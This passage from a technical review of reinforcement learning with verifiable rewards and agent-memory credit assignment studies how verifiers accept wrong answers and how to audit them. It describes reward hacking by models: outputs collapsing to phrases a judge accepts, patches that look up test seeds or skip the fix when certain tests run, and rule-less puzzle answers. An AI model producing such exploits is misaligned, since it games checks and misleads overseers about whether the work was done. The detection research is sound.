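A model can choose its method, but not whether that method gives the right answer. Suppose that initially 98% of outputs use ordinary arithmetic, which is right 20% of the time, and 2% use fake Python code, which is always wrong but always passes. The verifier looks excellent overall, with a false-positive rate of about 2.5% and J of about 0.975, but the average advantage is +1.91 for the fake code and −0.04 for ordinary arithmetic, because most attempts at arithmetic still fail. The update therefore favours right answers over wrong answers on average, but also favours the fake code over arithmetic.

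The fake code competes with the arithmetic, as the phrases competed with correct reasoning. Whether the fake code wins depends on how quickly the arithmetic improves, and J gives no information about that.

### How far this applies to real verifiers

The trigger words in these experiments are artificial, but some real verifiers have similar weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language-model judge that tended to accept outputs containing a phrase that typically opens a piece of reasoning. During training, 94% of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted. The other five did not, so chance probably affects whether a model finds such a weakness.

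A repeated error doesn't always spread. The gaps in the MBPP tests repeat just as reliably, yet Zhang found that suspected false positives didn't become more common among rewarded programs. A likely reason is that each gap is specific to one task. A program that passes three weak tests for one task doesn't help with the next, whereas an empty answer can pass the same judge on every problem.

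## Whether shared credit raises the score of steps that did not help

Even a perfect verifier judges only the final result. If an agent used five stored notes in a successful attempt, all five share credit for the reward, including any that were irrelevant or harmful. A useless note will also turn up in failed attempts, so its score might eventually fall to reflect its actual value. Systems that freeze the language model and score stored experiences are well suited to testing this, because researchers can compare each score with the experience's actual effect.

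### One cycle of MemRL

Zhang and colleagues' MemRL stores three things for each experience: an embedding of the task (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), a summary of what the agent did, and a score. For coding, terminal and database tasks, one cycle works as follows:

- MemRL compares the new task with the stored ones and keeps up to ten candidates whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
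- It ranks the candidates by similarity and score, with equal weight on each after rescaling, and gives the top five to the language model.
- The model attempts the task, and the environment returns a reward.
- The score rule, with a learning rate of 0.3, moves the score of every memory the model received towards that reward.
- A language model summarises the attempt, and MemRL stores the summary as a new memory with a score of 0.

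Suppose three of the memories have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the attempt earns a reward of 1. Their scores rise to 0.44, 0.65 and 0.93. The memory with the lowest score gains the most, regardless of how much it contributed.

After ten passes through the same tasks, MemRL solved an average of 77.2% of them across five benchmarks covering coding, terminal commands, databases, simulated household chores and expert-level questions. The model without memory solved 63.1%. MemP, which stores procedures but doesn't learn scores for them, solved 73.6%. On new tasks from four of the benchmarks, with the memories frozen, the averages were 79.4% for MemRL, 76.6% for MemP and 70.9% without memory.

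Another group, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), reports more mixed results in *UPLIFTMEM*. With the small model Qwen3-4B, MemRL raised the success rate on household chores from 43.1% to 54.3%, but lowered it on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 38.0% to 35.0%. With Qwen3-8B, MemRL lowered the WebShop rate from 41.6% to 36.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also show that MemRL's scores predict success, with the success rate rising from 21.5% in the lowest range of scores to 88.1% in the highest. Useful memories would produce this pattern, but so would memories that have no effect and that the system mostly retrieves for easy tasks.

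### What the convergence claim assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed task and memory, the expected score approaches the average reward for that pair. Each update closes 30% of the remaining gap, so less than 3% of the original gap is left after ten updates.

The score keeps fluctuating, as any score with a constant learning rate does. At the learning rate MemRL uses, its bound on the score's long-run variance is about 18% of the reward's variance, so two memories with success rates of 70% and 80% will often be ranked in the wrong order.

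The proof assumes that the language model, the grading and the mix of tasks stay the same, and that the system keeps updating the score for a given task and memory forever. MemRL doesn't ensure these continued updates, because it always takes the highest-ranked candidates. The proof also treats the average reward for a task and a memory as constant, but that reward depends on the other memories in the prompt, which change as scores change and new memories are added.

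MemRL also keeps a single score for each memory across all tasks. The score therefore averages over the tasks for which the system retrieves that memory, and this mix of tasks depends on the scores. To show that the process still settles, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps that each raise the same objective. They conclude that this guarantees stability and prevents the system from forgetting how to solve earlier tasks.

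MemRL's guarantee depends on raising the same objective at every step, but that objective increases with the scores, so it falls when a failure correctly lowers an inflated score. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply. In the experiment on expert-level questions, MemRL occasionally failed questions it had solved before. On average, these made up 4.1% of the failures in a pass, compared with 5.1% for MemP.

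Even if every assumption held, the score would converge to the average reward when the system retrieves the memory. That average can be very different from how much the memory adds to the reward. Zhang and colleagues list unclear credit among memories as a limitation.

### The memory-reward trap

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, give this problem a precise definition, using three success rates:

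- μ is the success rate observed when the system retrieves the memory.
- v₁ is the success rate if an experimenter inserts the memory, whatever the system would have chosen.
- v₀ is the success rate if an experimenter withholds it.

The two interventions use the same mix of tasks and the same other memories, so they isolate the memory's own effect:

own effect = v₁ − v₀

attribution bias = μ − v₁

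A memory is in the memory-reward trap if its own effect is zero or negative but μ is still higher than v₀, which makes it look better than no memory.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Without a certain memory, the agent solves 95% of the easy tasks and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The memory lowers both rates by 5 points, so inserting it every time would give 65%. But nine in ten of the tasks for which the system retrieves it are easy, so the observed success rate is

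0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

The memory itself lowers the success rate by 5 points, but attribution bias adds 20 points to the observed rate. The observed rate is therefore 85%, compared with 70% without the memory, so the memory appears to help even though it does harm. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting score of 0.5, its expected score rises to 0.79 after five uses and 0.84 after ten.

If a helpful memory raises success on hard tasks from 45% to 60%, and the system retrieves it only for those tasks, its score approaches 0.60. When this memory and the harmful one are equally similar to a new hard task, MemRL ranks the harmful one higher.

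A memory with no effect would still have a positive score, equal to the success rate its tasks would have had without it. This distorts the ranking because that rate varies between memories, depending on how hard their tasks are and how good the other memories retrieved with them are.

### Why more data and more exploration don't help

A larger sample reduces random error but leaves the attribution bias unchanged. Yang and colleagues show this for a score that is the plain average of n rewards. Measured against v₁, its expected squared error is

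(attribution bias)² + (variance of the reward)/n

In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.1275/n. It falls from 0.053 after ten uses to 0.0401 after a thousand, but never below 0.04. After ten uses, the average has an 82% chance of exceeding the 70% rate without the memory, and after a hundred, the chance is over 99.9%. More data therefore makes the system more likely to rate a harmful memory as better than none.

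Exploration can add to this problem, though it can also rescue a good path that had an unlucky start. Yang and colleagues tested this on a set of terminal tasks by deleting the instructions from 10% of MemRL's first-round memories. They kept the titles so that the system would still find those memories. They then ran MemRL for ten rounds with and without an upper-confidence-bound bonus, which temporarily raises the rank of rarely used memories.

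| System | Tasks solved in round 10 | Average positive updates to damaged memories | Damaged share of memories at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with exploration bonus | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

The bonus made the system try more of the damaged memories. Because the agent solved most tasks anyway, these empty notes often received credit for successes, which raised their scores. The damage also spread, because an agent that received an empty note tended to write another.

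Success was 0.8 points lower with the bonus, a difference of four tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. The near-doubling of positive updates is better evidence for the mechanism.

This kind of exploration changes how often the system uses a memory, but not the tasks for which the system considers it. The system still retrieves the memory for similar tasks, alongside other memories that may deserve the credit. If the system instead inserted the memory at random, regardless of the task and the other memories, μ would equal v₁ and the bias would disappear.

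### Four slots for each task

RoMeRL, the system that Yang and colleagues propose, limits how many memories can pick up false credit. It keeps at most four for each task:

- the most efficient successful attempt
- the first success that followed a failure
- the failed attempt with the highest score, if that score exceeds a threshold
- the most recent failure

When a new attempt replaces the memory in a slot, it starts with the old memory's score. The scoring rule stays the same.

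RoMeRL averaged 75.3% across ten measures on three benchmarks, compared with 72.4% for MemRL. On the terminal tasks, each RoMeRL memory received about 30 updates, compared with 5 for MemRL, and 9.0% of its memories had never been updated, compared with 44.9%. RoMeRL also stored 84% fewer memories and made 21% fewer calls to the language model.

RoMeRL's gain seems to come partly from which memories it keeps, not only from keeping fewer. Yang and colleagues built a version of MemRL with the same limit of four memories per task, which replaced the memory with the fewest updates. It solved 80.6% of the terminal tasks and 64.5% of the database tasks, compared with 82.4% and 68.0% for RoMeRL.

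Even so, a memory's score does not measure that memory's own effect. In the example above, the harmful memory's score would still approach 0.85 while it stayed in its slot. RoMeRL relies on replacement to remove such memories. If a good slot turns bad with probability γ at each step, and a bad one recovers with probability λ, the long-run share of bad slots is γ/(γ + λ). With γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, this is one slot in four. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure either probability, since that would require runs with and without each memory.

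The rule for the first slot could protect a spurious path. A program that skips part of the task and still passes may be the most efficient success, in which case it keeps the slot until a more efficient program passes.

### Counting how often a memory accompanies success

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a measure called Memory Worth and says plainly that it measures association, not cause. Each memory has two counters, one for successes and one for failures:

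Memory Worth = successes when retrieved ÷ (successes + failures when retrieved)

In the simplest version, every retrieved memory gets equal credit. A memory's successes divided by its uses estimates the same quantity as MemRL's score, but the two counts also record how much evidence there is. Eight successes in 10 uses and 80 in 100 both give 0.8, so a system can use the counts to decide whether to wait for more evidence before it discards a memory.

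Simsek proves that Memory Worth converges to the success rate observed when the system retrieves the memory. The proof lists six assumptions:

- The joint pattern of retrievals and outcomes doesn't change over time.
- The system always has at least some minimum chance of retrieving the memory.
- Given the history so far, retrieval is independent of the outcome.
- Every outcome is either a success or a failure.
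- A retrieved memory always receives at least some minimum share of the credit.
- The success rate when the system retrieves the memory stays constant, whatever happened before.

Taken literally, the independence assumption means that retrieving the memory makes no difference to success. The main step of the proof actually relies on the last assumption. For the result to be causal, retrieval would have to be independent of everything *else* that affects the outcome, such as task difficulty and the other memories.

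In simulations with 100 memories of known usefulness, the rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness reached 0.89 after 10,000 tasks when the system retrieved memories at random. Simsek then added 30 very useful specialist memories that the system retrieved only for hard tasks. The correlation fell to −0.33, which is worse than no ranking. Counting only hard tasks raised it to 0.14.

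Shared credit caused a different failure when the system always retrieved a useful memory together with one that barely helped. The first had a usefulness of 0.90 and the second, which Simsek calls a hitchhiker, had 0.05, but both ended with a Memory Worth of about 0.49. Their scores began to separate clearly only when the useful memory appeared without the hitchhiker in about 30% of tasks. In a test with real text, a note on reversing Python lists and a less relevant note on list methods both ended at 0.77 because the software retrieved them for the same questions. The measure did detect a memory that had become wrong, since the score of an outdated fact fell to 0.17.

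In one simulation, Simsek let the scores influence retrieval, and their correlation with the true success rates still reached about 0.90, even without forced exploration. This seems reassuring about lock-in, but each memory was one of eight in an attempt, so the true success rates ranged only from about 0.44 to 0.56.

 With scores this close together, the system favoured the best memories only slightly, so the feedback loop was weak.

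### Passing credit to a memory's ancestors

A memory can also help indirectly, by helping the agent write a better memory. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, try to reward this. When the agent writes a new memory, MemQ records the memories it had retrieved for that task as the new one's parents. Each retrieved memory then gets an error signal:

error = reward + γ × score of the new memory − score of the retrieved memory

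The discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the new memory's expected usefulness counts. MemQ also passes the error back to earlier generations. An ancestor d generations before the retrieved memory receives (γλ)^d times the error, where λ is also between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a parent receives 45% of the error and a grandparent about 20%, before MemQ averages and limits the changes.

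MemQ solved an average of 56.2% of new tasks on five benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for MemP and 53.2% for MemRL. When MemQ did not pass errors to earlier generations, its success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points on a coding benchmark, 4.4 on one for calling software functions and 4.9 on one for data science. The spacing between the coding scores suggests that benchmark had only about 35 test problems, so the drop there may be about three problems.

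These results suggest that ancestry is informative, but a link means only that the parent was in the agent's prompt. The parent may not have influenced the new memory. All memories retrieved together share the same reward, so a useless memory can gain credit when its own task succeeds and again when its descendants' tasks succeed. If the agent retrieves five memories each time and none repeat, one success can give credit to 5 retrieved memories, 25 parents and 125 grandparents.

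### Pheromone weights on a graph of steps

Some systems store steps instead of whole experiences. They can arrange the steps as a graph in which each edge leads from one intermediate result to the next, and update the edges as ant colony optimisation does. This family of search algorithms imitates the scent trails, or pheromones, that ants leave on routes to food. After each round, every edge changes as follows:

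new weight = (1 − evaporation rate) × old weight + deposits

Each success adds weight to every edge on the path, and the system chooses heavier edges more often. Evaporation lowers the weight of every edge, whereas the score rule leaves unused scores unchanged. At a rate of 0.1, an unused edge loses half its weight in about seven rounds, so the weight from an early lucky success fades unless the edge keeps appearing on successful paths. A sound step for a rare kind of problem loses weight in the same way.

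An edge's weight also depends on both how often the system uses it and how often the paths containing it succeed. Suppose each round has one attempt, a success deposits 1, and the evaporation rate is 0.1. If an edge is used in 60% of attempts and half of those succeed, its weight settles at 3. If another is used in 20% of attempts and 90% of those succeed, its weight settles at 1.8. If the system then chooses between them in proportion to weight, the second edge catches up on average because it receives a larger average deposit per use.

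Pheromone weights, like the scores in MemRL, reflect which steps accompany success, so a pointless detour that appears in every successful path receives the same deposit as the step that solved the problem. Evaporation doesn't correct this. Some versions divide the deposit by the length of the path, which favours paths without the detour but also favours short paths that pass a weak check.

### Running the task with and without the memory

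To measure an effect, a system needs to know what would have happened without the memory. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, get this by running every task twice. Their agent forecasts real events, such as the result of a football match. In one run it follows a guideline that it has compiled from the retrieved experiences, and in the other it has no memory. Once the outcome is known, each experience behind the guideline gets the same update:

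new weight = old weight + (error without memory − error with memory)

The error is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. In one football example, the error was 0.53 without memory and 0.25 with it, so every retrieved experience gained 0.28.

On 500 forecasts over ten weeks, the average error was 0.14 for Live-Evo, 0.17 with the weights held fixed, and 0.19 without stored experiences. With three other models, memory reduced the error by only 3% to 4.5%.

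Because both runs use the same task, its difficulty cancels out. In the earlier example, the agent would have solved 90% of the harmful memory's tasks without it and solves 85% with it, so the comparison correctly shows a loss of 5 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of the whole set of experiences and give each one the same credit, so the harmful memory's score can still rise if the other experiences in the set help enough.

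The weights also add up differences instead of averaging them, so an experience that reduces the error by 0.02 in each of 50 uses gains more weight than one that reduces it by 0.20 in each of four.

A system could test each memory separately by withholding it at random, but detecting small effects takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 85% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 680 attempts with the memory and 680 without it. MemRL's memories received an average of about five updates each in the terminal tasks.

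Liang and colleagues deal with this by training a small model to predict the effect of any set of memories, so that evidence about one set can inform the estimates for others. The system, UpliftMem, learns from the difference between runs with a set and runs without memory. It estimates what one memory adds from the difference between two predictions:

added effect = predicted effect of the set with the memory − predicted effect of the set without it

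Suppose the system retrieves the harmful memory with a companion memory that adds 10 points, and the two effects add up. The table shows what each system would learn about the harmful memory on average if Live-Evo used success rates instead of forecasting errors.

| System | Harmful memory alone | With the helpful companion |
|---|---|---|
| MemRL, RoMeRL, Memory Worth | Score approaches 0.85 | Score approaches 0.95 |
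| Live-Evo | Loses 0.05 per use | Gains 0.05 per use |
| UpliftMem | Effect of −0.05 | Effect of −0.05, if its predictions are accurate |

UpliftMem can separate the two memories only if its training covers enough different sets. Ordinary retrieval rarely tries sets with low predicted values, so Liang and colleagues add extra runs during training and choose those most likely to improve a decision. For a choice between two sets with a predicted difference d, the value of a run is

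s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × Φ(−d/s)]

where s measures how much uncertainty about the difference the run would resolve, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.2, a run is worth about 0.040 if the predicted difference is 0.1, but only 0.002 if it is 0.4, because the result is unlikely to change the choice.

The test used questions about when an agent should rely on its memory, with five existing memory stores and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was 41.7% with the stores' own retrieval methods and 66.5% with UpliftMem. It was 57.5% when UpliftMem scored memories separately and 55.9% when it chose the extra runs at random, so measuring memories in sets and choosing informative runs both seem to help.

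The trained model still has to predict effects for tasks it hasn't seen. Liang and colleagues left one of five question types out of training at a time. Accuracy was within about 2 points of the fully trained version for three types, but 20.3 points lower for questions about whether a memory applies outside its original context.

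## How to tell that training is rewarding wrong reasoning

A rising reward curve can mean that the model is solving more problems or that the verifier is accepting more of its wrong answers. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 80% during training. If 10% of the passing answers are wrong throughout, the share of correct answers rises from 45% to 72%. If the wrong portion of passing answers grows from 10% to 50%, the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40%, even though the reward curve is the same.

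Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that such cases can't be told apart even with a complete training record, including every prompt, response and verdict and the model's parameters and gradients. The proof compares two situations with the same verifier and starting model that differ only in which accepted answers are correct. Training never uses information about which accepted answers are correct, so both situations produce the same records with the same probabilities. An alarm based on the record alone would go off equally often in both.

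The proof allows any accepted answer to be wrong, but an engineer usually knows something about the task. With one faulty judge, 94% of outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". An engineer who saw this could suspect a problem because they know what a solution should look like, and that knowledge comes from outside the record.

### Comparing the reward with a stricter check

The basic test takes a random sample of rewarded rollouts and applies a check that would be too slow or expensive for every rollout, such as a much larger test suite or an expert's reading. The share that fails is an estimate of the false-positive share, meaning the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong. To get within five percentage points of the true share s with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

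n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) ÷ 0.05²

rollouts. The worst case is s = 0.5, which requires 385. If the share is around 10%, 139 are enough, but the auditor doesn't know that in advance.

The formula assumes independent rollouts. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on the same problem, so an audit with eight rollouts per problem would need about 4.7 times as many rollouts in total, or roughly 1,800. Taking one rollout from each of 385 problems avoids this increase. Detecting growth between an early and a late audit also takes more rollouts. With 385 in each audit, the difference has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and reducing that to five takes 769 per audit.

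A sample of this size can easily miss a wrong path that has just appeared. If the path makes up 1% of rewarded rollouts, the audit has a 98% chance of including it at least once, but at 0.1% the chance is only 32%. When the audit finds wrong rollouts with a common feature, their conditional advantage helps predict whether the feature will spread. The corresponding check for a stored memory is to run tasks with and without it.

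In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked code patches that developers had selected as training data because they passed their tests. Rajan took 873 patches that weren't copies of the official fix from a dataset used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, and ran each patch and the official fix on several inputs. On cases described in the bug report, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the official fix. A language model reviewed these differences and judged that 60 of the 873 patches were wrong (6.9%, with a 95% interval of 5.4% to 8.7%). One of the 60 checked for the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a prepared table.

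A second model reviewed the same differences and called 32 more patches wrong. The estimate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. This range is wider than the sampling interval, so a larger sample wouldn't have reduced the uncertainty much. In another dataset, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 rewarded rollouts (2.3%) were wrong, with an interval of 1.2% to 4.4%. No person labelled the cases in either audit.

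The stricter tests need checking too. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to catch wrong patches, the official fix failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result. Running each new test on a known correct solution is an easy way to catch this mistake. Even strict tests miss flawed positives, where wrong reasoning leads to a correct result, because they check only the result.

### Attacking the verifier before training

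An engineer can also look for false positives before training starts. Rajan tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and told it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the official fix.

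| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the official fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One of the patches skipped the fix only when it detected that either of two particular tests was running. In R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks made for training, 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable. Zhang cites an older range of 25–28.5% for the two benchmarks. Rajan's first version gave 28.6% (14 tasks) for SWE-bench Verified, but on three of those tasks the attacker had only reproduced the official fix.

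The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A clean result means only that this attacker found no exploit, and a stronger model may find one during training. The rate can also be too high, since a patch can differ from the official fix and still be valid. A hackable task shows only what a model could exploit. Zhang's audit sampled ordinary attempts from the model about to be trained, which gave a more direct prediction of where wrong solutions would earn reward.

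Fuzzing automates the search for verifier bugs by altering answers in known ways and checking whether the verifier accepts the wrong ones. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this for maths answers, calls to software tools and short programs. Verifiers with deliberately planted bugs accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers, which mostly shows that fuzzing can find planted bugs.

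Ray's test of existing software is more informative. The open-source answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full test, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third checker rejected all 80 faulty tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore include how many answers the verifier could read and how many correct ones it accepted.

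Another kind of fuzzing starts from a correct output and damages it. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks, using changes such as added noise, shuffled rows and missing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when every location the task asked for was missing. An AI agent with up to an hour per task had found no exploit in any of the 61 tasks it finished, including four of these five. Damaging the outputs revealed values that the grader didn't check, whereas the agent had looked for shortcuts that a model might take.

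Other benchmarks have such gaps too. MathConstruct is a set of problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit in which MathConstruct's verifiers accepted all 127 invalid objects that applied to them. In another audit, the verifier of KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, missed 16.9% of demonstrated faults.

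### Restating the problem

Some shortcuts depend on details irrelevant to the problem, such as the names of the objects in it. When those details change, a sound solution still works but the shortcut fails. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles in which the model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones.

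In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A sound answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which labels both trains correctly but contains no rule. The ordinary verifier accepts both answers because it checks only the labels.

The test checks the same model answer twice, the second time after renaming the trains and cars (train0 becomes t1, for example) but keeping colours and other properties the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

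| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 | Sound rules in the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7% |
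| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

On the hardest puzzles, the ordinary verifier would have given GPT-5 nano a score of about 77% instead of 3%. Some answers also disguised the list. For example, GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions named individual cars. Renaming also exposes this version.

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. The models they classed as trained without RLVR took none, but OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B also took none, even though both were trained with it. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, took 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

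Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained OLMo-3 7B on these puzzles with the ordinary verifier and tracked what reward the renamed check would have given. The two rewards rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising, which on its own would have looked like steady progress, but the other levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In a second run, which used the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

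A wrong rule can pass the renaming check if it doesn't mention any names. In the two-train example, "a train goes east if it has no blue car" passes both checks but may fail on a third train. New examples would expose that mistake. Renaming Alice and Bob wouldn't have exposed the flawed AIME solution, but changing 2,024 to 2,023 would have. The tester therefore has to guess what the shortcut depends on before choosing what to change. Helff and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle, in which the answer is a rule that software can apply to a renamed problem. When the answer is a single number, the model has to solve the changed problem from scratch.

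### Reading the reasoning

Finding flawed positives, which are right answers reached by unsound reasoning, requires someone to read the steps. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students check the reasoning in MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models gave the right final answer to 117 of the 146 problems that ask for one (80.1%), but the students found the reasoning sound in only 58 (39.7%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning. The most common faults in the flawed solutions were logical fallacies and guessing.

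These figures don't show that training caused the flaws, because Guo and colleagues didn't examine the models before reinforcement learning. Their standard is also strict, since a solution fails if even one step doesn't follow from what came before.

Experts can't read every rollout quickly enough, so Guo and colleagues also built an automatic judge, ParaStepVerifier. It splits a solution into steps and has a language model check each one against the problem and the earlier steps. The model checks for listed kinds of error, such as circular reasoning, and a single bad step means the solution is rejected. The table compares ParaStepVerifier with other ways of using the same model as a judge. Missed flaws and unjustified rejections both lower the F1 score.

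| Judging method | F1 with QwQ-32B | F1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 52.9% | 75.9% |
| Whole solution, with the list of errors | 66.7% | 82.8% |
| Step by step, without the list | 57.6% | 73.7% |
| Step by step, with the list (ParaStepVerifier) | 74.3% | 83.4% |

For Gemini, nearly all the improvement came from the list of errors. F1 alone doesn't show how many flawed solutions a judge misses. A judge that scored 52.9% missed 64% of them if it rejected no sound solutions, and fewer if it rejected some. A judge that rejected all 146 solutions with a final answer would have an F1 of 75%, because 88 of them were flawed.

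Later studies give clearer error rates. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as judges of competition proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (a Youden's index of 0.53 to 0.75). A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading led the judges to reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

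Naik and colleagues found two common ways judges miss an error. Some repeat the flawed argument and approve it. Others supply a missing justification themselves and then treat the proof as complete. One of their remedies makes use of the second habit by asking the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Combining 12 judgements made with different instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

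Finding the exact step that went wrong is harder. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small recent models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on solutions with known errors. Without the right answer, the models identified the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. They did better on logically invalid steps (71–77%) than on a category that includes missing conditions (48–59%). Giving them the right answer made little difference.

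A judge can also lack the knowledge it needs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a judge that read whole proofs caught 8 of 10 invalid ones. The errors it missed were false mathematical claims inside well-organised arguments. A stricter method that required tracing outside knowledge at each step rejected all 10, but the test contained only 21 proofs.

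Some shortcuts contain no wrong step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem that asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, searched for primes nearby and multiplied groups of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the final multiplication proves the answer. The solution is therefore not a flawed positive under Ding and colleagues' definition. Whether it should count against the model depends on what the training is for.

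To detect such shortcuts, Ren and colleagues used a majority vote of three models. Compared with experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers to hard problems came from shortcuts, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel misses more shortcuts than it wrongly flags. That is true only if shortcuts are common. With these error rates, the panel would report

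flagged share = 0.61 × true share + 0.17 × (1 − true share)

so a true share of 5% would appear as 19%. The flagged share is too low only when the true share is above about 30%. The rate of false alarms must vary, however, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. An audit that relies on a model as its judge should therefore have experts check some of the same rollouts, including ones that the judge approved.

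### Tracking confidence in the right answer

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, look for a sign of sound reasoning that doesn't require judging the steps. They stop the model after each step and measure the probability it gives to the known right answer. The gain from step k is

gain = log(probability after step k) − log(probability before step k)

If the probability goes from 5% to 10%, 40% and then 90%, every step has a positive gain. If it goes from 5% to 3%, 4%, 2% and then 90%, only two of the four steps have one, which suggests that most of the reasoning didn't lead to the answer.

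Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5 sort solutions with right answers into coherent and spurious ones. On average, the coherent solutions had a larger share of steps with a positive gain. Steps with large gains also tended to be important. In one solution, introducing the formula that links a cubic equation's coefficients to its roots made the right answer about 125 times as likely. But the comparison depends on GPT-5's sorting, and a difference between group averages doesn't mean the measure can reliably classify a single solution.

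They also prove that the average gain can't be negative, but only for steps that the model would write if it were given the answer. A model given the answer can write a convincing but invalid argument for it, and the proof covers that argument too. In the AIME example, the flawed solution settled on the numbers from 1 to 10. Each step towards adding them up would probably have raised the model's confidence in 55, the right answer.

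## How to prevent or undo the reinforcement of wrong reasoning

The remedy depends on why the wrong reasoning gained weight. If a sound path lost out by chance despite accurate feedback, a lower learning rate and continued exploration help. If a spurious path gained weight because the system kept trying it, randomised search, more even weights or action dropout give the alternatives a better chance. But these methods don't change the reward, so they can't correct for a verifier that accepts wrong results or unsound reasoning.

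### Correcting the update for random errors

Engineers who know how often a verifier makes mistakes can adjust the training update to allow for them. Cai and colleagues derived two ways to do this. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, so that J = 1 − m − f. The backward correction changes the reward:

corrected reward = (reward − f) ÷ J

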